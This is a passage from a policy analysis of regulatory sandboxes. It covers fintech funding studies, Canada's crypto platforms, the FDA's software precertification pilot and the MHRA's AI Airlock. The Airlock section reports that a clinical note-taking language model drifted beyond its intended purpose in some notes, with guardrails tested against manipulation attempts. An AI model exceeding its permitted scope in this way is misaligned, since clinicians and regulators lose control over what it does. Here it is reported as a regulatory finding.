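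Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, asked whether sandbox firms did well because the sandbox helped them or because the FCA had attracted and picked better firms. They paired each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up in the same industry, founded in the same year. They then compared the sandbox firms with their pairs, and also compared the sandbox firms before and after entry.

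The sandbox firms were larger than the firms they were paired with, averaging 22 employees against 11, and were more likely to raise money in any given quarter. But they were no more likely to do so after entering the sandbox than before. In the raw figures, they raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mattered more for screening firms than for speeding up their progress.

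| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the main funding comparison | 56 | 38 |
| Main comparison | Firms that entered later | Similar firms that never entered |
| Quarters in which a sandbox firm raised money | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Change in that share after entry | Up 3.1 points | Down 0.9 points, not statistically significant |

### Why the two studies disagree

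The choice of comparison group probably isn't the main reason the findings differ. Hellmann and colleagues also compared early entrants with later ones, much as Cornelli and colleagues had, and still found no gain after entry.

They suggest that part of the answer is how Cornelli and colleagues set up their statistical model, which lets the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. Unless the researchers first subtract the average from each characteristic, the main estimate describes a firm that scores zero on all three, which here would be a brand-new firm outside London without a male chief executive. Suppose entry adds 30% to the funding of firms outside London and nothing to that of firms in London, and half the firms are in London. The average gain would be 15%, but the main estimate would be 30%.

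The 15% figure also can't be read as a percentage, because it depends on the unit of money. Most firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logarithms. If a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, this measure rises by 0.01 when the unit is $100 million, which the summary figures imply they used. It rises by 0.69 when the unit is $1 million and by 6.9 when it is $1,000. Cornelli and colleagues also found a positive effect with methods designed for data with many zeros, so the direction is more trustworthy than the size. The 50% increase in the chance of raising money avoids this problem, because it depends only on whether a firm raised anything.

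The two teams also studied different firms and periods. Hellmann and colleagues left out firms that were more than seven years old when they entered the sandbox, and looked at no more than three years before and after entry. Cornelli and colleagues included a firm that was 58 years old in 2019, and their data go back to 2014 for every firm that existed then. These differences may explain why firms raised money almost three times as often in one team's sample as in the other's.

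The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. With only 38 sandbox firms, Hellmann and colleagues could not measure the change after entry precisely. Their estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, and the 3.1-point rise found by Cornelli and colleagues is well within that range. Hellmann and colleagues have good evidence that the sandbox attracted or selected stronger firms, but they haven't ruled out that it also helped those firms after entry.

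### Other firms in the same industry

Hellmann and colleagues also looked at firms outside the sandbox. When a start-up entered the sandbox, more fast-growing companies appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of the existing ones raised money after a year. The researchers checked nine quarters for each outcome, so chance could explain one or two of these results, though probably not the strongest.

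Hellmann and colleagues suggest that firms copy what the regulator has already accepted. Their example is Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which lets the public buy shares in start-ups. The platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify their own understanding of the risks after short online tutorials and quizzes. A later platform would know that the FCA was likely to accept the same arrangement. They don't say that this agreement came out of the sandbox, but a sandbox could spread such information in the same way.

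Having more new firms enter the market is a benefit for a regulator whose job includes promoting competition, but sandboxes may not always achieve this. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) cites a World Bank survey in which policymakers around the world gave mixed reports on whether their sandboxes had increased competition. Firms that copy whatever the regulator has accepted will also copy the regulator's mistakes. If online quizzes turned out to be a poor test of whether investors understand the risks, every platform that adopted them would have the same weakness.

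Neither study tests whether the FCA's rules improved. Investors will put more money into a firm whether the sandbox has taught the regulator to write clearer and better rules or to be lenient with firms like this one. Cornelli and colleagues say their results don't necessarily mean that sandboxes benefit society overall, and that it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability. To measure learning, a researcher would have to examine the rules and what happened to the customers they were meant to protect.

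### Canada's crypto platforms

The closest evidence on rules comes from Canada, where securities regulators relied heavily on sandboxes to decide how to supervise online platforms for trading cryptoassets. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) traces what the regulators did and when.

The platforms had to enter the sandbox because broad prohibitions in securities law covered much of their business, and they needed exemptions to operate legally. The regulators used their ordinary powers to waive or modify rules for individual firms, and attached conditions to each exemption.

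The greatest danger to clients was that a platform's managers would steal their money and cryptoassets or fail to look after them. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) explained that many platforms kept control of their clients' cryptoassets, so clients had only a claim against the company. The collapse of the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX in 2019 showed how little such a claim might be worth. In March of that year the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the umbrella body for the country's provincial regulators, asked for comments on a *Proposed Framework for Crypto-Asset Trading Platforms* (2019), with requirements adapted to the platforms' new features and risks. According to Sarro, the regulators' efforts reduced the danger to clients' assets.

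The regulators were less successful at spotting new dangers. Sarro found that they tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities firms, or after it had harmed enough customers to draw public attention. In February 2023, for example, they told unregistered platforms to accept stricter conditions or leave Canada. According to the law firm Dentons, the conditions were meant to protect investors from the solvency problems and other failures that hit several major platforms in 2022, the year the exchange FTX collapsed.

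Officials could have learned about both kinds of risk without a sandbox. They already knew from ordinary brokers that a firm may misuse its clients' assets, and FTX was in the news. A sandbox is most useful if it reveals a problem before customers get hurt, and Sarro found that the regulators fell short on this. They might have done worse without a sandbox, but testing that would require comparing Canada with a country that regulated similar platforms differently.

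When Sarro wrote in early 2025, 19 platforms were still operating under temporary individual waivers, long after they had nominally left the sandbox. The waivers' conditions sometimes differed between platforms, with no public explanation. Regulators also tolerated trading in stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to hold a steady value) during 2023 and 2024, although they had said publicly that it violated the waivers' terms. Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) still describes platforms that operate under transitional arrangements while they work towards full registration.

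In a fast-moving market, it helps that a regulator can change an individual waiver quickly. A general rule written in 2019 might have needed rewriting after 2022. But outsiders have a harder time challenging a waiver than a proposed rule. If nobody explains why one platform has easier terms than another, a consumer group has little to object to, and the officials will have heard mainly from the platform. A sandbox could produce informational bias in this way, although Sarro's evidence doesn't establish that the terms were too generous.

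Sarro recommends that regulators decide in advance when general rules must replace waivers and how to monitor products after they leave the sandbox. He also recommends using sandboxes to test new ways of achieving the goals of existing rules, including consumer protection, rather than treating innovation as a goal in itself.

### The case that sandboxes teach regulators badly

Hilary Allen, a law professor, is a long-standing critic of sandboxes. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reviews a decade of them in finance and warns governments against rushing to copy them for AI. Her argument about learning has four premises:

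1. Firms decide whether to apply and officials choose among them, so the firms in a sandbox are not typical of the industry.
2. Once a regulator has chosen a firm, it wants the firm to succeed and becomes less critical of it.
3. A regulator that wants its own firms to succeed will be reluctant to share what it learns from them.
4. Regulators can learn about new technology in other ways, without relaxing any rules.

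If all four are true, the hope of learning is a poor reason to give up protections for the public.

There is good evidence that the firms in sandboxes are unrepresentative. Allen points out that regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about firms whose products already comply with the law, or about firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them. In Canada, the OSC reported that many crypto platforms had not registered and said they didn't have to. Officials then narrow the group further, and Hellmann and colleagues' comparison suggests that firms in the sandbox are stronger than similar firms outside it.

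An invented market of 100 triage vendors shows how much this could matter.

| What the vendor does | Number of vendors | Serious errors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complies already, so doesn't apply | 40 | 1 |
| Claims that the rules don't cover its tool | 30 | 8 |
| Applies and is turned down | 20 | 5 |
| Applies and gets in | 10 | 2 |

The average vendor's tool makes 4 serious errors per 1,000 patients, but tools in the sandbox make only 2. If officials assume that the sandbox is typical, they will underestimate the error rate by half. The effect is the same as when the vendor sent in results only from its best hospitals, except that here the regulator helped choose the sample. If nearly all vendors already complied, the sandbox would instead make triage tools look more dangerous than they are.

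Officials know they are seeing a selected group, so they can allow for it, at least roughly. The selection also matters less for some questions. A regulator that wants to know which of its rules are blocking new products should talk to the firms being blocked, and these are the firms most likely to apply to a sandbox.

The premise about sponsorship rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Allen argues that a regulator that nurtures a firm becomes partly responsible for its success. She calls such a regulator a "cheerleader", a word she borrows from Deirdre Ahern, another legal scholar. Officials who hear mostly from industry may also come to share its view of the world, which resembles the cultural capture that Kwak describes.

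The funding studies give this some indirect support. The FCA insists that it doesn't pick winners, but firms told the consultancy Deloitte that admission made them more credible to investors and customers. If they're right, a sandbox firm that later cheated its customers would make the FCA look bad. A regulator in that position might watch the firm more closely or be slow to admit that anything was wrong. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the FCA took action against former sandbox firms and against similar firms that were never in the sandbox, for the same kinds of misconduct.

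There is less evidence that regulators are reluctant to share information. Allen says that regulators running separate trials may withhold information from one another, and recalls that financial agencies failed to discuss shared risks before the 2008 crisis. She also describes an attempt by an international network of regulators to let firms test products in several countries at once. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, and the network has not run a second round. Each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country in which it wanted to operate, which would be difficult even if the regulators shared everything, so the poor results don't show that they withheld information.

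Regulators do share some information with each other. In a speech about its sandbox, the FCA described an agreement with its Australian counterpart to exchange information so that innovative firms from either country could enter the other's market more easily. But a regulator sharing information to help firms expand might be less willing to pass on their failures than their credentials.

### What regulators and firms say in reply

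In a 2017 report, the FCA judged its own sandbox a success. According to Allen's summary, the FCA said the sandbox had brought products to market faster and perhaps more cheaply, helped firms raise money, allowed more products to be tested, and let officials build consumer protections into new products. Allen observes that most of these are benefits to firms. The consumer protections come closest to showing that the FCA learned something, but part of its evidence was that it had worked with firms to design special safeguards for the tests. That doesn't show whether the safeguards worked or whether any became general rules.

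Although Ahern uses the word "cheerleader", she argues in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers* that sandboxes benefit both firms and regulators by filling a gap while the law catches up with new products. Without a sandbox, officials may have to choose between banning a product they don't understand and ignoring it.

The strongest reply to Allen is that officials can't learn from firms that won't talk to them. Fahy examined why firms joined the UK's regulatory sandbox and how they got on with its staff. In *Fostering regulator-innovator collaboration at the frontline*, Fahy explains that innovative businesses are often small, inexperienced and mistrustful of regulators, and argues that direct contact with frontline staff encourages them to cooperate. A start-up afraid of enforcement might tell a case officer about a problem it would never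 mention in a written comment.

This makes learning more likely but doesn't show that it happened. Fahy's research on why firms took part draws on a questionnaire answered by 36 UK fintech firms and interviews with 21 senior managers. Managers can say why they joined and whether they trusted their case officer, but they are unlikely to know what the FCA did with the information. They also have reason to speak well of a scheme that helped them.

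Trust can also work against learning. If Gailmard and Patty are right about which officials firms confide in, a friendly sandbox may bring in more information but also lead to more lenient rules. In that case, Fahy's and Allen's accounts could both be true of the same case officer.

### Looking for a rule that came from a test

The most direct evidence of regulatory learning would be a rule that a regulator wrote or changed because of something it saw in a sandbox. To show that connection, a researcher would need the regulator's view before the test, the test's result, and a later decision that cites the result or is hard to explain without it.

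No published study appears to document a clear case. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* relies on earlier legal scholarship when it calls the learning that sandboxes can deliver "invaluable" and says they may show a regulator whether its existing framework needs to change. It also notes that many fintech sandboxes in EU countries have no basis in statute and that some have no transparent operating rules. That gives officials wide discretion and makes it harder for outsiders to reconstruct what the officials learned.

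Canada offers partial evidence that regulators used what they learned in a sandbox. The CSA lists several documents that it published under the leadership of its sandbox committee, starting with a notice on cryptocurrency offerings in August 2017 and including the 2019 consultation on trading platforms. So the officials who ran the sandbox also helped write guidance for the whole industry, and they presumably drew on what they had seen. But most of these documents explain how existing law applies to new products, which officials could have worked out from the firms' applications without watching anyone trade.

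The individual decisions are a better record of officials changing their minds. The CSA lists one from October 2016 for AngelList, an online platform for investing in start-ups, with amendments in June 2018 and March 2019. These dates show only that the terms changed. If the regulators published what they had learned between versions, outsiders could check whether the new terms followed from the evidence.

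The FCA's sandbox cohort for stablecoins offers a better chance to find a link between tests and rules, because a regulator can immediately use test results that bear on a rule it is still writing. A researcher could compare the rules that the FCA proposed before the tests with the final ones. Changes alone would prove little, since proposed rules often change. The evidence would be stronger if the FCA had published its open questions in advance and then explained how the tests answered them. It would be strongest if the firms disliked an answer, because lobbying could not easily explain that answer.

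### Questions that need a live test

Regulators might have learned most of what they wanted to know without a sandbox. *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and a working group set up by a United Nations envoy, reviewed the early schemes, drawing on interviews with more than 40 regulators and other experts in over 20 countries. It concluded that most of the regulatory questions raised in sandbox tests could be resolved without live testing. Regulators could often get similar results more cheaply from an innovation office, where staff meet firms and answer their questions but don't suspend any rules.

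The working group's members included the payment companies Ant Financial and PayPal, so it had no obvious reason to be hostile to schemes that help fintech firms. Allen relies on the finding, which supports her premise that regulators can learn in other ways. She also cites the same interviews as showing that almost two-thirds of the regulators had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. The case officers who make a sandbox useful to firms are expensive, and a small agency that assigns its few technical experts to the job will have fewer left for inspections.

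The interviews took place when most sandboxes were only a few years old, and they record the opinions of officials and experts. The working group cautioned that there was little hard data. Its conclusion applies to most questions, not all, and the others could be the most important for safety.

The regulator could settle many questions about the triage tool in a meeting. It could tell the vendor whether the law treats the tool as a medical device, which records the vendor must keep and who is responsible when a clinician follows a wrong ranking. It could measure the tool's accuracy on old patient records without exposing anyone to risk. But it couldn't find out from records whether nurses stop checking the rankings carefully after a few weeks of good rankings. It would have to watch the tool in use, in ordinary hospitals as well as excellent ones, for long enough that the staff forget about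 the test.

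## What health regulators learned from pilots and sandboxes

Health regulators in the United States and Britain have asked software companies to volunteer for pilots, hoping to learn how to oversee products that change every few weeks. Both countries treat software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device. In the pilots, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly examined companies, while Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) mostly examined products. Neither has reported watching clinicians use a product for long enough to see whether they stop checking its output.

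### Certifying the company

Since 1976, American law has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk, and a company usually needs FDA clearance or approval before selling a riskier device. This works better for a pacemaker, whose design may stay the same for years, than for software that its developer wants to update every month. In July 2017 the FDA began piloting a different approach, called precertification. It closed the pilot in September 2022 and published its findings in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

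The idea resembles restaurant inspection, where an inspector checks the kitchen but doesn't taste every dish. The FDA planned three steps:

1. **Appraisal.** Officials would examine how a company builds, tests and maintains its software, and whether it has what the agency called a culture of quality and organisational excellence.
2. **Shorter review.** A company that did well would submit less evidence about each new product.
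3. **Monitoring.** The company would track how its products performed after release and share the figures with the FDA.

Precertification would make patients safer only if a company's quality is a good guide to the safety of its products. Suppose 50 excellent vendors and 50 ordinary ones each make one triage tool, and 10% of the excellent vendors' tools are unsafe, compared with 40% of the ordinary vendors'. If reviewers examine all 100 tools and catch 80% of the unsafe ones, 5 unsafe tools reach hospitals. If they skip the excellent vendors' tools and use the time to catch 95% of the ordinary vendors' unsafe tools, 6 reach hospitals. With the other figures unchanged, precertification would let fewer unsafe tools through only if fewer than 7.5% of the excellent vendors' tools were unsafe.

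The FDA needed to know how often good companies make bad products, but its pilot could hardly have measured this. The agency assumed that rigorous processes lead to safe software. All nine participating companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, were volunteers that presumably expected to do well. Without some badly run companies for comparison, officials couldn't test whether well-run ones make safer products. Nine is also too few to measure a low failure rate. If each company had submitted one product, and 10% of such products were unsafe, there would still have been a 39% chance that all nine were safe.

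### Why the pilot stayed small

The FDA stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions.

Another legal limit reduced the number of products in the pilot. The FDA could formally try its new approach only on devices going through De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. When the FDA approves a device this way, it also sets the requirements for any later device that is substantially equivalent. Requirements written for one volunteer would therefore have bound competitors who had never joined the pilot. The FDA explained that it couldn't try the approach on a broad sample of devices or limit the legal effects to those in the pilot.

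The FDA also couldn't make the nine companies hand over anything that existing law didn't already require. They volunteered much more, but each built software and measured quality in its own way, and officials struggled to turn the results into a method they could apply consistently to every company. The companies could also have left out their worst figures, and the FDA had no power to find out whether they had, though it didn't accuse any of them of doing so.

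Critics had foreseen some of these problems. In October 2018, three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA to question its legal authority for the precertification programme and ask how it would keep patients safe. Four years later, the agency concluded that the programme was not practical under its current powers. It could have learned part of this without a pilot, since both the paperwork rule and the limits on its power to demand data were already law in 2017.

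### What the FDA's tests found

In the retrospective tests, FDA staff went back to applications that the agency had already decided to see whether a summary of the company's appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. They found that it could work as a brief statement that the company was precertified, which reviewers would simply accept, or as a detailed report, which they would study. Summaries of intermediate length "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had no first-hand experience of an appraisal. An agency that relies on firms' summaries of their own tests is likely to have the same trouble.

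In the prospective tests, firms that volunteered submitted new products through the De Novo route, and the FDA reviewed each application as normal. It also assembled a "mock" package of the evidence it would have had under precertification, and compared this with the full application. Only the normal review counted towards the decision, so the experiment exposed no patients to extra risk. The comparison let officials see what the shorter package left out, and few sandboxes have such a good check. But officials had few devices to compare, and the FDA decided that De Novo applications weren't the best way to test the idea. Its final report gives no count of how often the two packages would have led to the same decision.

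Officials also learned that in-person appraisals went into considerably more depth than remote ones, and that figures showing whether a company's processes worked were more informative than written procedures alone. The FDA collected 250 such indicators and measures and sorted most of them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawals of a faulty update). But it had deliberately begun without fixed criteria to avoid narrowing the design too early, and the first appraisals were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. If the FDA had chosen its criteria in advance, it could have compared the companies better but might have missed measures it didn't know to ask about.

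The FDA's most useful finding from the pilot was that, for moderate-risk devices as a whole, appraising the company couldn't replace reviewing how well each product works in patients and how secure it is. The agency couldn't yet identify even low-risk devices for which appraising the company would be enough. Companies that joined hoping to skip reviews wouldn't have wanted this conclusion, so lobbying probably doesn't explain it.

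The FDA asked for legislation that would supplement the existing routes. It wanted continuing access to objective data on companies and products so it could shorten reviews and act on problems after release. In December 2022 Congress gave it something narrower, a legal basis for approving a company's planned updates in advance. The agency had been developing that idea separately, so the change in the law is weak evidence that the pilot influenced Congress.

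Outsiders can't check much of what the FDA learned. Some of the companies' information was commercially confidential, so the agency published general observations without linking them to particular participants. A researcher can see that the FDA considered complaints a useful measure, but not which companies had many complaints or whether their products were less safe.

### Inside the AI Airlock

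The MHRA opened its sandbox, the AI Airlock, in April 2024. The pilot year drew 36 applications, and the agency worked with four. In the second phase, 51 developers applied and the agency chose seven, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Micro and small enterprises made about three-quarters of the applications. The agency chose products that raised questions it wanted to answer, so these products, like the firms in financial sandboxes, aren't typical of the market.

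Phase 2 had three kinds of test. In a simulation, experts and developers discussed scenarios around a table. In a virtual test, the product ran on a controlled set of data. In what the MHRA called real-world testing, the product ran in its intended setting but separately from patients' care, using retrospective or synthetic data. All seven products went through a simulation, but only three had the other two kinds of test. For the other four, the agency's evidence was mainly what people said about the products.

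The Airlock brought in more outsiders than the FDA's pilot did. A committee of experts from the National Health Service (NHS), other regulators, universities and the Approved Bodies (the organisations that certify medical devices in Britain) advised the project teams and questioned their findings. In February 2026, the agency and the PHG Foundation, a non-profit think tank, ran three workshops with clinicians, patient representatives and the developers. An outside research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated the programme.

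The developers still did much of the work. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, which covers the pilot, describes how manufacturers worked with the agency's experts to design and carry out the tests. Phase 2 followed the same pattern, as three of its products show.

| Product | Who designed the test | Where the evidence came from | Who wrote the case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS, which writes up medical consultations | Tortus AI and MHRA staff | The company's virtual tests, and a run alongside real use | Tortus AI |
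| PANProfiler Colorectal, which reads slides of tissue for signs of cancer | Panakeia and MHRA staff | The company's comparison of two versions of its product, and a literature review | Panakeia |
| DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions by urgency | DeepX Health and MHRA staff | Discussion at a workshop | DeepX Health |

The MHRA describes each case study as "the candidate's own exploration". It doesn't say who held the test data or whether its staff could examine the raw files. While the companies interpreted their results, MHRA officials advised them. The officials then combined the seven case studies with comments from the workshops and the committee. When the agency updated its report in July 2026, it had not yet published the case studies, so readers had only the agency's account of what the companies had reported.

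### A note-taking tool that exceeded its purpose

TORTUS listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's notes. Whether British rules treat such software as a medical device depends heavily on its intended purpose, which its maker defines. Software that only writes down what people said may fall outside the rules, while software that suggests a diagnosis probably falls within them. Tortus AI and the MHRA wanted to know at what point note-taking software becomes a medical device.

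The product showed signs of going beyond note-taking in about 39% of real-world notes when its guardrails (controls on what the model can produce) were off, and in 20% when they were on. No one had programmed it to do this. The agency concluded that a language model can go beyond its intended purpose through its own behaviour, and that a disclaimer won't prevent it.

This finding was unwelcome to developers, because a product that influences diagnosis may need much more evidence before it can go on sale. Tortus AI therefore had little reason to invent it, which makes it more believable. But the company had some reason to show that its guardrails help, because they are part of what it sells.

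A second finding is harder to explain as advertising. The company tested two safeguards, first in a virtual environment and then alongside real use. The Shell removed invented content in both settings. The Context Guardrail, which was meant to block users' attempts to manipulate the model, greatly reduced scope drift in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the model. A regulator that had seen only the virtual tests would have credited the product with a protection that made little difference to ordinary notes. Members of the expert committee concluded more generally that a developer can prepare its product for rare attacks and overlook the ordinary variation that occurs in practice.

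These results are hard to reconcile. If the Context Guardrail made no significant difference in real use, something else must explain the fall in drift from 39% to 20%. The Shell may have caused it, or the two figures may come from different measurements. The MHRA doesn't explain, and an outsider would need the company's case study, and perhaps its data, to find out.

### Companies' evidence about lighter rules

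Panakeia's case study concerned a rule the company would like relaxed. A maker of medical software may need a new assessment after a significant change to its product, but the guidance is old and unclear about what counts as significant. Panakeia compared two versions of its software and concluded that the update improved performance without changing the product's purpose or risk. If so, a full reassessment would only have delayed a better product.

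But Panakeia, which wanted to avoid reassessment, also ran the comparison. To verify the result, the MHRA would need slides that the company hadn't used in development, and it says that data for regulatory benchmarking must be independent of the manufacturer. Britain has no agreed national set of slides for this yet, and the agency notes that it's unclear who would be responsible for one. It did treat the case as a reason to clarify the guidance, not as proof that such updates are safe, and it warned that an overly relaxed system could let harmful changes through.

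Octopath, another tool for reading slides, raised a similar problem. Workshop participants heard that it detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. Chemical staining suggested that many of the extra cells really were dividing. The tool may therefore be better than the experts a regulator would normally compare it with, and scoring it by how often it agrees with them would be unfair. But false alarms would also raise the count, so the regulator would need independent staining results to tell whether the extra cells were really dividing. The presentation also covered a model that caught about 91% of true cases but whose performance varied noticeably from week to week.

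### Whether clinicians keep checking

The MHRA's main insights from phase 2 include the weakening of human oversight, which is also the open question about the triage tool. If a developer relies on clinicians' checks as a safeguard, and clinicians come to trust the product and check it less, the safeguard is weaker than the developer claimed.

TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 in real-world testing, which means that about 11 in every 1,000 items it produced were wrong. People at the workshops observed that such good results might make users less careful. They were probably right to worry, but the Airlock didn't measure whether this happens. A test that keeps a product apart from patients' care can't show how clinicians behave once they depend on it.

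If clinicians at first catch 90% of those 11 errors, about one remains in every 1,000 items. If they later catch only half, between five and six remain. Five times as many errors would then reach patients' records, although the software and its precision score hadn't changed, so a regulator that monitored only the software would miss the increase.

Workshop participants suggested monitoring how long clinicians spend on each output and how much they edit it. Both are easy to record but hard to interpret, since a clinician may edit less because the notes have improved. The regulator could learn more by having hospitals insert known errors into practice records and counting how many the staff catch, early on and again after several months.

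DeepX Health raised a more deliberate version of the problem when it asked whether a developer could get advance approval for a plan to reduce clinicians' confirmation of its tool's results in stages. The MHRA reports that such a change could alter a product's risks even if the underlying model stays the same. That finding would be unwelcome to a company hoping to save clinicians' time, but it came from discussion, so officials still don't know how much checking a tool like this needs.

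In defence of the tools, clinicians pointed out that they can't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own notes, so an AI that makes one error in 100 may be no worse than current practice. Participants also argued that a single accuracy score isn't enough, because it counts a misspelt name and a wrong dose equally.

### What each regulator could observe for itself

Both agencies depended on volunteers, but they saw different things.

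| | FDA precertification pilot | AI Airlock, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Nine companies | Developers of seven products |
| What officials saw directly | Companies' staff and working methods, and full applications for a few products | Test plans and workshop discussions |
| What they relied on companies for | Performance figures and any extra information | Test results, analysis and case studies |
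| Main check on the companies' evidence | The normal review of the same product | Questions from outside experts |
| What outsiders can read | General findings not linked to any company | Named products and headline results |

The FDA could check individual products better, because it could compare the shorter package with a full application. But the company also supplies most of a full application, even if the law determines its contents. The MHRA heard from more people who could question a developer's assumptions, but an expert in a workshop can't discover a failed test that the company never mentioned. Neither agency reported running a company's software itself on data the company had never seen.

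### What the outside evaluation measured

Woodnewton's independent evaluation mostly examined how the programme worked and what people thought of it, rather than how much the MHRA learned. The evaluators interviewed participants, sent questionnaires and observed some activities. They asked companies whether the programme had met their expectations, and gathered the views of partners, patients and the agency's team.

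Participants were very satisfied, and praised the programme's management and the open discussion between regulators and industry. The MHRA says the evaluation also found clear evidence that its staff had learned and become more capable, but doesn't describe that evidence. Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence of what officials learned, as it was in Fahy's interviews with fintech managers.

The evaluators could have measured what officials learned by asking them, before and after the tests, how often they expected a product like TORTUS to go beyond its intended purpose. Someone with no stake in the product could then have checked the later answers.

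The complaints may be more informative than the praise. Some participants found the workshops too theoretical, or felt that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. Technical experts wanted 6 to 12 months for testing instead of the roughly five available. Others asked for more AI specialists on the programme. The most common concern was that the Airlock's insights had not yet led to clear guidance, and the evaluation identified learning about possible regulatory solutions as the main area for improvement. Participants were much more confident that the sandbox was pleasant and useful to them than that it had improved the rules.

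### From the Airlock to the National Commission

The Airlock's best opportunity to influence rules was the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body that the MHRA set up in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. The MHRA stated in *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) that the Airlock had contributed directly to the Commission's evidence.

The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report* sets out what the Commission received from the Airlock, and most of it concerns gaps in the current rules:

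- Existing guidance gives developers little direction on using artificial patient data in tests. If one AI model generates the data and another judges the results, they may share the same mistakes.
- Standard methods of managing risk don't fully deal with invented content, or with models that answer the same question differently each time.
- The rules say little about how far a developer must be able to explain its product's output, or to whom.
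- The system for reporting problems after release was not designed for products whose performance changes over time.

The Commission reported on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices, public access to safety information and stronger enforcement powers. It also proposed staged authorisation, which would let hospitals use a new model early under close supervision. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a health technology news article, adds that the Commission wanted wider use of sandboxes and fines for manufacturers that break the rules. On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*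 (2026).

Several recommendations match the Airlock's findings. Continuous monitoring would help catch products like TORTUS that behave differently in real use. The Commission also worried about Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, many of which companies register by self-declaration. Members of the Airlock's expert committee had pointed out that nobody verifies the stated purpose of these devices before they go on sale.

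The Commission had many sources besides the Airlock sandbox, and more than 12,000 people took part in its engagement work. In its call for evidence, 65% of respondents wanted more monitoring after release, according to HTN. The MHRA describes the recommendation on monitoring as a direct response to workshops with 78 members of the public. The Commission might well have made it without the Airlock. A recommendation that developers test their guardrails with ordinary users as well as simulated attackers would be easier to trace to the sandbox, because that lesson came from a specific and surprising result there.

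Companies could also reach the Commission without going through the Airlock. Digital Health's *Commission launched to help accelerate NHS use of AI* (2025) reported that the Commission's experts included people from Google and Microsoft. ABHI, an industry association, contributed to the Commission's technology working group. Another association, techUK (2026), wrote that it had engaged closely with the Commission's chair and the MHRA's chief executive over the past year. Patient groups and research institutes also took part, so the Commission heard a wider range of views than regulators hear in a typical sandbox. Still, one company's claim could have reached the Commission through a case study, an association and an expert member, and looked like three independent pieces of evidence.

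The Commission is now influencing the Airlock in turn. Applications for the Airlock's third phase opened on the day of the government's response, with themes based on the Commission's recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). This phase will focus on monitoring products after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). With three years of funding, the MHRA could follow a product long enough to see whether clinicians' checks weaken, if it tests products that clinicians rely on.

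The agency also promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, the subject of Panakeia's case study. Companies wanted easier updates, and regulators in several countries were already moving towards them, so a new safeguard based on the tests would be better evidence than easier updates that the agency had learned from the tests.

Guidance on note-taking software suggests that a finding can be slow to affect how regulators classify a product. The MHRA recently confirmed that some products intended only to transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review are not medical devices under current law, HTN reports. The Airlock had found signs that one such product exceeded its intended purpose in a fifth of its notes, even with guardrails on. Guidance can't change the legal definition, and the agency says manufacturers remain responsible for keeping their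 products within their stated purpose. The agency will consult in 2027 on which AI products should count as medical devices and how to classify them.

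## Whose evidence has shaped AI rules so far

The health agencies were mostly adapting old rules for medical devices. Governments have also begun to write rules specifically for AI, and if the fourth premise is right, these will tend to favour the firms that supplied the information. Few of these rules are binding yet, so researchers have mostly studied what commenters submitted, which is easier to measure than the effect of the submissions.

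### What firms put in writing

Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information. They excluded 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals, as well as campaign letters and appended reports. They then used an AI model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments, and compared types of commenter while controlling for comment length.

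| Commenter | All sources, relative to a business | Research articles, relative to a business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | No reliable difference |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Businesses cited websites more than any other type of source.

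These results are evidence against information capture through comments. A firm trying to overwhelm officials with technical material would presumably cite a lot of it, but businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation. Officials who read the whole file would find plenty of research from people with nothing to sell, and could use it to check the firms' claims.

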